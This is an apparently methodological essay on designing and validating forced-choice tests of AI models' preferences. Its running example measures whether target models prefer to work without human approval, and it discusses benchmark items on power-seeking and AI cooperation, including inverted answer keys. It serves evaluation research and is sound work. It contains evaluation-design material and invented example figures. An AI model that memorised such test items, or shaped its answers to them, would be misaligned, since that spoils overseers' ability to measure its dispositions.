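Barr and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of letting items differ in their overall level (random intercepts) but not in how strongly they respond to the experimental change (random slopes). In designs where each item appears in both conditions, this shortcut can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. A forced choice compares two versions of the same scenario, so the scenario's general appeal, such as that of planning a budget, cancels out. The term s_j therefore describes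 how the preference varies between scenarios. This makes it a random slope, and leaving it out would repeat the error that Barr and colleagues describe.

In a balanced test, the variance of the estimated preference is roughly

τ_s²/(number of scenarios) + τ_w²/(number of phrasings) + τ_u²/(number of pairs) + noise from repeated trials

Running the same items again shrinks only the last term. With 500 pairs built from 25 scenarios and 4 phrasings, and with τ_s = 0.8, τ_w = 0.5 and τ_u = 0.5, the scenarios contribute 0.64/25 = 0.026, the phrasings 0.25/4 = 0.063 and the pairs 0.25/500 = 0.0005. Phrasing changes the preference less than the scenario does, but it adds the most uncertainty because there are only four phrasings. Four phrasings are also too few to estimate τ_w well.

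μ describes a typical scenario, so converting it to a choice rate doesn't give the average rate over all scenarios. If μ is 1.10 and the scenarios have a standard deviation of 2, the typical scenario has a rate of 0.75, but the average is about 0.67. The average is lower because rates can't exceed 1, so scenarios above μ raise it less than scenarios below μ lower it.

### How too few items change what a test measures

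Most discussions of item sampling concern generality, or whether a result would hold for other items. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that construct validity is also at risk. If one man and one woman run an experiment and participants treat them differently, the cause could be gender or any other difference between those two people. They consider the functional sample size in this case to be one, however many participants take part.

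Their example from research on eyewitnesses shows how misleading this can be. Some studies had found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference and others found the reverse. Most had filmed a single child and a single adult reading the same script. Wells, Turtle and Luus instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven jurors rate each one. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups, so the earlier results may have depended on which child and which adult were filmed.

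Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments in which the same stimulus appears in every condition, which covers part of a minimal pair. Both options concern the event budget, so the budget can't explain a preference between them. The only limitation of using just budgets is that the conclusion is less general, and adding scenarios makes it broader. But the words that express the contrast differ between the options, so a test with a single phrasing has the same weakness as one built on a single template, and adding phrasings helps establish what the conclusion is about.

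Two or three phrasings are better than one but still weak evidence. Wells and Windschitl calculate that if children and adults don't differ on average, two randomly chosen children will still both score higher, or both score lower, than two randomly chosen adults a third of the time. Chance agreement is even more likely in a preference test. If the target model has no overall preference and each phrasing pushes it one way or the other at random, two phrasings will agree half the time, and five will all agree one time in 16.

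A real preference can also appear reversed in the results, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. In their example, adults are more credible than children on average, but the two distributions overlap by about half, and a randomly chosen child is more credible than a randomly chosen adult 10.7% of the time. For a preference of 0.5 in log-odds and a τ_w of 0.5, about 16% of phrasings would make the target model appear to favour approval. Running more trials with one of those phrasings would only make the wrong result more statistically significant.

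Researchers easily miss the problem when a study is described by its categories instead of its specific items. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists and students a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. People helped the man 88% of the time and the woman 57%. When the description called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied objected that the study needed more men and women. When it named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Quoting the items exposes the same problem in claims about preferences. A reader who sees "the model prefers 'make the final cuts yourself' to 'send the proposed cuts for approval'" is more likely to ask about other wordings than one who sees only "the model prefers autonomy".

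### Why 500 pairs can hold the information of 75

A writing model can produce thousands of pairs in an afternoon, but many will be variations on a few situations. Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 28 days and records 56 meals eaten by only seven cats. Each cat has its own tastes, so the company learns less about cats in general than it would from 56 cats eating one meal each.

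The scenarios here correspond to the cats. Suppose a researcher has 500 pairs, with 20 variations on each of 25 scenarios, and records one choice per pair, balancing the order of the options. The target model picks the option without approval in 60% of the pairs. Choices within a scenario have a correlation ρ of 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variance in choices lies between scenarios. The scenarios' underlying choice rates therefore differ quite a lot, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 27 percentage points.

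If every choice has variance v, the average of m choices from one scenario has variance

[m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v]/m² = (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term in the numerator comes from the individual choices and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairings of choices that share a scenario. The bracket on the right is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample size is 500 / 6.7 ≈ 75 pairs.

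Ignoring the clustering, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 4 points, so the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.64 and the preference looks secure. With an effective sample of 75, the margin is about 11 points. The interval then runs from 0.49 to 0.71, which includes 0.50, so the data are compatible with no preference at all. (With only 25 scenarios, a *t* distribution is more accurate and widens the margin to nearly 12 points.)

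More variations on the same scenarios barely help:

| Scenarios | Pairs per scenario | Total pairs | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 6.7 | 75 | ±11.1 points |
| 25 | 200 | 5,000 | 60.7 | 82 | ±10.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.2 | 227 | ±6.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 | ±4.3 points |

Using ten times as many pairs from the same 25 scenarios adds the equivalent of only about eight independent pairs. The effective sample cannot exceed 25/0.3, or about 83, however many variations are used.

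The researcher can get the right margin without knowing ρ in advance by calculating a choice rate for each scenario and dividing the standard deviation of the 25 rates by √25. In this example the standard deviation would be about 0.28, giving a standard error of 0.057, the same as from the design effect. If the choices were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 0.11, so the larger spread is a sign of clustering. This method assumes that scenarios are the only clusters. If all 25 share four phrasings, it still understates the uncertainty, and the researcher needs the full mixed model.

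Comparing two target models on the same items is often more precise than measuring either one. Some scenarios make working alone more attractive to both models, and subtracting one model's rate from the other's removes this shared effect. If the difference between the models averages 8 points over 25 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error is 3 points and its margin of error is about 6. The researcher could say with some confidence that one model leans further towards working without approval, even if neither model's own rate clearly differs from 0.50.

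### Items written by someone who knows the hypothesis

These calculations assume that the items were drawn at random, but somebody chose them. Forster (2000) asked researchers to predict which of two words, matched on the usual properties, people would recognise faster. The researchers did better than chance, so they evidently knew things about words that their matching criteria left out. Given this result, Balota, Yap and colleagues worry in *Megastudies* that such knowledge inadvertently influences which items researchers select.

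Being able to predict the responses doesn't prove that anyone used that ability. Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, tested this more directly by randomly giving undergraduate experimenters one of two opposing hypotheses about how people attribute mental states to groups, then having them write the test sentences. Online participants' ratings of how natural the sentences sounded tended to favour whichever hypothesis the writer had received. The experimenters never met the participants, so the influence must have come through the items.

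A writing model is in a similar position if its prompt begins "Write 100 pairs to test whether AI models prefer to avoid human oversight". Its training text probably includes many discussions of that behaviour and stories about it. It may choose situations in which asking for approval is plainly a nuisance, such as when a manager takes three weeks to reply, or situations in which not asking is plainly reckless. The first kind of item raises the choice rate and the second lowers it, and both can pass a check for length, tone and a correct label. We don't know whether models do this to the same degree as Strickland and Suben's undergraduates, but it is easy to test.

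The test is to repeat their experiment with the writing model in the undergraduates' place. One set of prompts would state that target models probably prefer to work without approval, another that they probably prefer to ask, and a third would give only the definition of the contrast. If the target then chooses to work without approval at rates of 0.68, 0.55 and 0.61, changing the stated expectation from one preference to the other moves the result by 13 points. Giving every prompt the same list of scenarios would isolate the effect on wording, while letting the writing model invent the scenarios would also include the effect on which ones it chooses. To adapt Forster's procedure, the researcher asks the writing model to predict the target's choice on each pair. Good predictions would mean that the writing model knows enough to bias the items, though not that it has done so.

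Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid selecting items by hand. Balota and colleagues favour collecting responses to thousands of words instead of hand-picking 10 or 20 for each condition. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science*, a paper on experiments with artificial languages, recommends automatic randomisation, on the correct grounds that random selection removes the bias of whoever would have selected the items. But generating items with a model is automatic without being random, and drawing at random from 5,000 pairs written by one model preserves whatever slant that model gave to the pool.

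### What random effects can't repair

A mixed model with random effects for items treats them as a sample, but this may not justify generalising to other items. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely model the variation among people but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them, and that this can dramatically inflate false positives. *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, a commentary on that article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, accepts that there is a problem but disputes the remedy. It argues that in many common designs the stimuli differ systematically, not randomly, so adding random effects is inappropriate and doesn't justify a general conclusion.

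In an invented example, the target model chooses to work without approval 80% of the time when the stakes are low and 40% of the time when they are high. The researcher wants the rate across an equal mix of low-stakes and high-stakes tasks, which is 60%. The writing model, left to choose, makes 360 of its 400 scenarios low-stakes. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, with a margin of about 4 points even when each scenario supplies just one pair. The interval runs from 72% to 80%, which excludes the correct rate of 60%.

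Random effects for scenarios don't correct an estimate centred in the wrong place, because they are defined as deviations from the mean of whatever process produced the items. Their variance measures how widely the scenarios scatter around 0.76, which can't show that 0.76 is the wrong centre. Generating 4,000 scenarios would only narrow the interval around 0.76.

Wells and Windschitl, following the statistician David Kenny, maintain that researchers can treat stimuli as random even if they did not sample them randomly. This is compatible with the commentary if the conclusion is limited to further items from the same writing model and the same prompt, and is not extended to office work. Such a conclusion is still better than one about these 400 items alone.

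The statistical model should include stakes as a fixed effect, with a separate estimate for each level. The researcher can then weight the two rates equally and recover 0.60, but with only 40 high-stakes scenarios, the margin of error doubles to about 8 points. It would have been 4 points with 200 scenarios at each level. Weighting could not have corrected the average if the writing model had produced no high-stakes scenarios. An average of 0.60 also describes neither kind of task well, so the researcher should report the two rates at least as prominently as the average.

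### A sampling plan

Word researchers already have a tool that does much of what a preference test needs. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), in *LexOPS*, describe a program that first takes the researcher's conditions and the tolerances for matching, such as equal length and nearly equal frequency. It then draws a word at random for one condition, draws a match at random from the unused words within the tolerances, and moves on to another word if there is no match. It also varies which condition it starts from, so that no condition always sets the standard for the others. The words in its built-in database come largely from published collections of real language. A writing model has no such pool behind it, so the researcher has to define one:

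1. **List the kinds of situation before anyone writes a pair.** For work without approval, the list might cross five areas (money, hiring, contracts, software and public statements) with high or low stakes and with whether people normally ask for approval. That makes 20 kinds. Job descriptions, company approval policies and logs of real requests are better sources for the tasks than the writing model's own suggestions.
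2. **Decide how much each kind counts.** If the claim is about a particular company's work, the weights can follow how often each kind occurs there. Without such a standard, equal weights are reasonable, with separate results for the kinds that matter most.
3. **Draw scenarios at random within each kind, and prefer more scenarios to more variations.** For a margin of 5 points around a rate of 0.60, with ρ = 0.3, the researcher needs 369 scenarios with one pair each, 240 with two pairs each or 124 with 20 pairs each. The last option takes about 2,480 pairs. Two pairs with different phrasings per scenario is a sensible compromise, provided that the phrasings also vary across the whole set.
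4. **Keep the hypothesis out of the writing model's prompt.** The writing model has to know the contrast it is expressing, but not which option anyone expects the target to choose or that the pairs will test an AI system. It should receive the scenarios that the researcher drew instead of choosing its own.
5. **Fix the exclusions before the target model sees an item.** The rules should specify the tolerances for length and tone, how many human judges must object before an item goes, and what replaces it. The replacement should be the next random draw of the same kind, because some kinds of task are harder to write well and would otherwise thin out. The researcher should also record every scenario for which the writing model could not produce an acceptable pair.

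Excluding items after seeing the target's choices can make a weak preference look stronger. Suppose the target chooses to work without approval on 60 of 100 items, and the researcher then reviews the other 40 and drops 10 as unclear. The rate rises from 0.60 to 60/90, or 0.67. All ten may really be unclear, but the researcher would probably have found unclear items among the 60 too if they had checked.

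## Comparing model-written with human-written items

When one model writes every pair, its habits can affect all of them, even if the scenarios are well sampled. A second set of items, written by people from the same definition, can help detect such effects. If both sets measure the same preference, the target model's choice rate should be about the same on each.

### The Advanced AI Risk questions

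Perez and colleagues' tests of advanced AI risk contain about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 behaviours, such as seeking power or cooperating with other AI systems. People wrote about a third, and a model wrote the rest. In 2024, researchers gave both kinds to two models and compared how often each model chose the answer that showed the behaviour.

The average gap between the human-written and model-written questions was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so the two sets would lead to opposite conclusions about whether it tends to seek power.

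The researchers ran the questions four times and found significant differences for 14 of the 16 behaviours. Repeated runs show only that a gap would recur on the same questions. But with roughly 500 human-written and 1,000 model-written questions per behaviour, chance differences between two independent samples would mostly be within about 5 points. Some questions appeared ten times or more, so the effective samples were smaller, but average gaps of 14 and 23 points are still hard to attribute to chance.

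The 88% is less reliable because the researchers also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, so that the harmless answer counted as the harmful one. They don't say whether they corrected this before calculating the rates. If they didn't, Haiku actually chose the power-seeking answer 12% of the time, and the gap is 13 points in the other direction instead of 63. Other model-written questions contained stray tags, or hints such as "PICK THIS" next to an answer.

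A simple classifier could tell model-written from human-written questions with 99% accuracy using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This surprised the researchers, who could hardly tell the questions apart by reading a sample. They had a model describe the differences, and its answer listed formality, readability, real-world context and topic. Formatting may also have helped the classifier, because only the human-written questions had uniform headings. The classifier's accuracy shows that the two sets differ, but not that the differences affect any answers.

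The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini score every question for quality from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. The judge came from a different model family than the writer, which guards against a bias toward its own family's text but not against the general tendency of models to favour model-written text. The scoring rules also gave at most 7 to questions that simply ask what a model prefers, and reserved higher scores for realistic situations in which it has to act, so some of the difference may reflect the type of question rather than how well it was written.

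### Topics explained more than style

The researchers then had a newer model write the questions again from the original definitions and examples. The average gap fell to 2–3 points, but only after they extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about those. The topics included the appeal of power, supervising others and the US presidency. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. Guessing would give 50% if the sets were the same size.

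The classifier could still often recognise the new questions as model-written, but they drew nearly the same answers as the human-written ones. The original gap therefore seems to have come mostly from the questions' topics and less from how a model words them. It is unclear exactly how much each contributed, because the newer model also made fewer mistakes and the researchers don't report how large the gap was before they prescribed the topics.

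For the approval items, a researcher can estimate the shares by sorting both sets by topic. Take again a writing model that makes 90% of its tasks low-stakes, and suppose that people split theirs evenly:

| Kind of task | Share of human-written items | Choice rate | Share of model-written items | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 50% | 0.80 | 90% | 0.82 |
| High stakes | 50% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.44 |
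| All | 100% | 0.600 | 100% | 0.782 |

The gap is 18.2 points. The rates averaged over the two authors are 0.81 for low stakes and 0.42 for high stakes, so the 40-point difference in topic mix accounts for 0.4 × (0.81 − 0.42), or 15.6 points. The average mix is 70% low-stakes and 30% high-stakes, so the differences within topics account for 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04, or 2.6 points.

Copying topics from the human-written set makes the two sets agree, but it doesn't show that those topics were the right ones. The researchers left the copied topics out of their final questions because the human-written set didn't cover everything they wanted to test.

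All of this is now history. The original writing model was an early Claude from 2022, and both tested models are obsolete.

### Newer comparisons

A more recent comparison concerns ability rather than preference. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA on negation and DROP on quantities. Both tests rely on small edits. In CondaQA, a model must answer the same question correctly for an original passage and three edited versions. One edit, for example, changes which of a man's possessions survive a fire.

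Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students compared human-written and model-written items. For five of the six types of item, they chose the model's version as the better match to the instructions more often than the human one. But most of the tested models found the model-written items easier, and on CondaQA the ranking changed. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly for all four passages:

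| Tested model | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

Llama fell from first place to last, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 and 44 questions. At those sizes, each percentage has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, so chance could explain some of the reordering. On DROP, the five models kept the same order by main score. The finding most applicable to preference items is that experts can read and approve items but still miss a difference in how models respond to them.

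Alzahrani found a similar mismatch between approval and results in experiments on people. In *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli* (2025), people rated AI-made and human-made materials, and other participants then took part in experiments that used the AI-made ones:

| Experiment | What AI supplied | Ratings, AI against human | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
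| 1, English | A voice reading sentences | 69.3 against 65.8 out of 100 | On hearing "eat", listeners look at the cake before anyone mentions it | Unclear |
| 2, Arabic | A voice reading sentences | 68.6 against 81.3 out of 100 | Listeners use a singular verb to anticipate a singular noun | Found in native speakers |
| 3, English | Sentences by ChatGPT | AI higher on a five-point scale | People read a phrase faster after one with the same structure | Not found |

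The materials that people rated worst produced the expected effect, but the ones they rated best did not. In the first experiment, webcams tracked the eyes of 26 people who spoke English as a second language. One analysis found the effect and another didn't, and Alzahrani counted this as a failure to replicate. In the second, 21 native speakers of Arabic showed the effect, while 43 second-language speakers showed it late or not at all. In the third, 31 second-language speakers read phrases like "a diligent student" in 982 milliseconds after a phrase with the same structure and 1,018 after one with a different structure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

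Only the third experiment tested model-written text, and its result can't be attributed to the model's writing. Alzahrani compared the result with an earlier published study instead of giving the human-written sentences to the same readers. The earlier study primed its readers with two structures and found an effect only in the interaction between them, while Alzahrani used one structure. The first experiment also differed from its original study, testing second-language speakers instead of native speakers. A fair comparison has to give both sets of items to the same subjects under the same conditions.

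A comparison should check whether the model's items are more concrete than the human-written ones. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) reports that established personality questionnaire items are often broad ("I am always prepared"), while models tend to write concrete ones ("I consistently meet deadlines for my assignments"). For the budget, a person might write "spend it however you think best" and a model might write "approve invoices up to €500 without sign-off". A target model could easily accept the second kind of freedom and decline the first.

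The other study, *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues, 2025), started from a validated 18-question questionnaire on how closely people notice their own bodies. ChatGPT created one new version by rephrasing each question and another by writing 18 questions from a short description. The new items were worded similarly to the originals, but the versions differed in how many underlying traits explained people's answers and in the levels of a trait at which they measured most precisely.

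### What agreement and disagreement can establish

When the two sets disagree, either could be at fault, because human authorship alone is not evidence that items are valid. The 2024 researchers found faults in both sets, and Strickland and Suben's undergraduates wrote sentences that favoured whichever hypothesis they had been given. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) warns that evaluators who write their own prompts may build in their own idea of the construct and then "discover" it in the results. It recommends established questionnaires that come with evidence of validity.

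In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Two sets of forced-choice pairs by different writers fall between the two. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on who wrote the items, but both writers may have made the same mistake. For example, if both worked from the same example pair, in which "make the final cuts yourself" was the shorter option, both may have kept making that option shorter.

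A statistically non-significant difference also doesn't show that two sets of items agree. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases of conflicting information. The average score for recognising the conflict was 0.360 on the natural cases and 0.322 on the synthetic ones. Because the p-value was 0.12, the paper describes the synthetic cases as replicating the difficulty of the natural ones. But that p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.09 lower on the synthetic cases to 0.01 higher. To claim that two sets agree, a researcher has to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the whole interval falls within it.

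If model-written and human-written items give different results, either something other than the intended preference affects at least one set, or there is no single preference to measure. Campbell and Fiske list three reasons why two methods might disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is actually several tendencies and each method measures a different one. In the last case, a target model might have one tendency when offered broad freedom and another when offered spending limits in euros. The researcher would then have to redefine the construct, because replacing the items would not help.

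### Two preferences, two authors

The difference in average rates between the two sets does not show whether they rank target models in the same order. Two sets can differ by 20 points on every target and produce the same ranking, or have equal averages and produce unrelated rankings.

Campbell and Fiske's matrix addresses the ranking. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores. Here the traits are preferences and the methods are authors. Suppose a writing model and a group of people each write items for two preferences that should have little to do with each other: working without approval, and creative tasks over repetitive ones. The correlations across target models might be as follows, with each set's reliability in brackets:

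| | Approval, by model | Creative, by model | Approval, by people | Creative, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, by model | (0.90) | | | |
| Creative, by model | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Approval, by people | 0.35 | 0.12 | (0.85) | |
| Creative, by people | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.86) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Scores for the same preference by different authors should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.35 and 0.40, which may be enough if there are many target models.
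- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different preferences by different authors. They are, since the latter are 0.10 and 0.12.
- They should also be higher than the correlation between different preferences by the same author. They exceed the 0.15 for people but fall far short of the 0.70 for the model.
- The preferences should relate to one another in the same pattern whoever writes the items. Checking a pattern takes at least three preferences.

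The model-written items fail the third requirement. The two preferences correlate at 0.70 when the model writes both sets of items, but at about 0.11 when the model writes one set and humans write the other. Campbell and Fiske would attribute most of that difference to the method. For example, the writing model may give the more confident wording to the option with the target attribute in every item. Target models that tend to choose confidently worded options would then score high on both preferences. A researcher with only the model-written items might mistake the 0.70 for evidence of a general preference for freedom.

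Such results are common in psychology. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Desai and colleagues found the same tendency in bias tests for language models. Models' rankings on gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were more alike than their rankings on gender bias in different benchmarks.

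A low correlation between scores from model-written and human-written items can also have statistical causes. People usually write fewer items, which makes the scores from those items less reliable. If the reliability of the human-written approval items were 0.40 instead of 0.85, the correlation of 0.35 would correspond to 0.35/√(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.58, between error-free scores. A restricted range among the target models also lowers the correlation. If they all come from similar training and lean towards approval to about the same degree, scores from even two good sets of items will correlate weakly.

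In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but correct them for measurement error and test each one for significance. They also argue that the "method" may deserve study in its own right. If a target model will mostly receive its tasks from other models, the researcher also wants to know how it responds to model-written instructions.

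### How many target models this needs

With 20 target models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.69. Detecting a true correlation of that size 80% of the time takes about 62 models. Showing that a correlation of 0.70 is higher than one of 0.35 takes about 65 models, using a test that accounts for the two correlations sharing a set of scores.

Intervals from real data can be wider than the formula predicts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.40 across 25 models, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Models from one developer also resemble one another, so 65 variants of a few models would provide much less information than 65 unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belonged to 31 families, therefore resampled whole families to calculate their intervals.

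Few researchers can test that many models on two preferences, but those with only one or two target models can still compare the model-written and human-written items scenario by scenario.

### A matched comparison

1. Draw the scenarios first, then give each one to a person and to the writing model with the same definition. Use at least ten people, so that one person's habits don't stand for human writing in general. Neither author should see the other's pairs or know which result the researcher expects. If the writing model will choose its own scenarios in the real test, compare a sample of those separately, because matching removes the effect of its choice of topics.

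2. Set the length and format before anyone writes. For example, each option might have 8 to 15 words, with the option without approval longer in half the pairs. A program should put every pair into the same layout with the same question. Format can matter a great deal: when Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders. Don't have a model shorten the people's pairs, since that would make them partly model-written.

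3. Apply the same checks to both sets, and hide the authors from the judges. If either version of a scenario fails, remove both, so that the topics still match. Report how many pairs failed for each author.

4. Choose the largest acceptable difference before seeing any results. Then give the target model both versions of every scenario, in both orders, and average the differences in choice rate. Suppose the target answers consistently but makes opposite choices on the two versions in 20% of scenarios, equally often in each direction. The differences then have a standard deviation of √0.20, or 0.45. An 80% chance of showing that the true gap is under 5 points takes about 700 scenarios, while a limit of 10 points takes about 175.

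5. If the sets disagree, have the writing model reword the people's pairs without changing their content, and test those as well. Suppose the choice rate is 0.60 on the people's pairs, 0.62 on the reworded ones and 0.75 on the model's own. Rewording then accounts for 2 of the 15 points. The other 13 come from what the model takes working without approval to involve, so the researcher should compare the two authors' pairs against the definition before changing anyone's prose.

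## Testing whether the score predicts other behaviour

Even if pairs written by people and pairs written by a model give the same choice rate and pass every check, they show only which of two short descriptions of work the target model picks. It may act differently when it has a real budget to plan. To find out, the researcher needs evidence from outside the items, such as what the target model does later or what happens inside it when it reads a task.

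### What coherent choices show

One argument for taking forced choices seriously is that they fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and predicts that the model will tend to pick the outcome with the higher one. They found a high degree of coherence among choices sampled independently, and more of it in larger models. Researchers who use their method typically fit

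P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

where μ is an outcome's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted it to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back, on average.

A model that answered at random could not produce coherent choices, but coherence is not enough to determine what the scores measure. Suppose a target model always picks the more polished of two texts. If A is more polished than B, and B more polished than C, the model will also pick A over C. Its choices will fit a utility function perfectly, but the "utility" will be polish. Any rule that scores each text and picks the higher one produces coherent choices, so coherence can't be used to distinguish a consistent preference from a consistent response to style.

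In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), five models ranked 36 possible donation recipients by preference and, as a control, in alphabetical order. The alphabetical rankings were nearly perfect, but this isn't evidence that the models prefer names early in the alphabet. The alphabetical rankings were unrelated to the preference rankings, so alphabetical order could not explain the preference rankings. A researcher could use rankings by length or polish in the same way.

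Coherent choices can also depend on how the researcher presents the options. In Buchanan and Foster (2026), *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, meaning they formed almost no cycles. Yet moving an investment to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, but the presentation changed its strength, which is what a choice rate of 0.75 measures.

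### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice produces an answer even from a model that has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of letting 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends". For each model, they ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, once from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and once from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model chose between two actions that served different values. They call the second ranking "revealed", but the model only picks an action in a story and never has to carry it out.

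When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, how closely the two rankings of values matched varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions, and ranking the values by the non-neutral answers, improved the match markedly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

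Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing weak comparisons, which seems plausible. The later fall occurred because many models answered the dilemmas neutrally so often that too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. The low correlations therefore suggest that forcing an answer had created much of the apparent ranking, but they don't show that the models' choices contradict their stated values. With only 16 values, the correlation for any one model is imprecise, so the pattern across models is better evidence than the figure for Llama.

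A model wrote the dilemmas too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 yes/no questions about AI risk into ten scenarios, so patterns in its writing could have affected all the choices between actions.

For the event-budget items, the researcher can run every pair twice, with and without a third answer, "no preference". Here are invented results for two target models that look identical when they have to choose:

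| Target model and question | "Yourself" | "For approval" | No preference | Rate among choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, forced choice | 150 | 50 | not offered | 0.75 |
| First model, third answer allowed | 70 | 10 | 120 | 0.88 |
| Second model, third answer allowed | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0.50 |

The first model still leans towards working without approval when it is allowed to decline to choose. The second leans that way only when it has to choose, so its 0.75 may come from a minor cue, such as the wording, that breaks ties. The number of neutral answers is harder to interpret, because a developer may have trained a model to avoid expressing preferences.

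### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama and colleagues tested whether preferences predict behaviour. To measure each model's preferences, they compared 72 recipients in all 2,556 possible pairs. They then observed the same model in separate queries, so its earlier answers could not influence the later ones.

| Later behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
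| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
| Completing longer tasks with tools to win a donation | No significant difference in any model |

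The score correlates most strongly with the behaviour most like the original test. Asking the model which of two recipients a user should support is nearly the same as asking which one it prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the model to use its own preferences. Refusals are better evidence because refusing doesn't involve choosing between recipients. But a model that is merely cautious about controversy might both choose a controversial recipient less often and refuse more requests about it.

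The effects on accuracy were tiny. In the model with the strongest relation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance to count an effect in two of the five models as weak evidence and an effect in four as strong, so they reported weak evidence. They acknowledge that they could have missed small effects in the longer tasks, where they used only ten recipients per model.

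Preferences can also affect choices that shouldn't depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a separate context, a user asked for a completely random pick between two of them. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model was given a clock as a source of randomness. Some correlation remained partly because the model often read the time before deciding which digits would favour which activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

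This is stronger evidence than the donation advice, because the model followed its ratings against an explicit instruction. But the ratings may reflect the model's estimate of what is good for the user as well as its own preferences, and Betley and colleagues could not fully separate the two. Both tests also use descriptions of the same activities, so a preference for certain wording could affect both.

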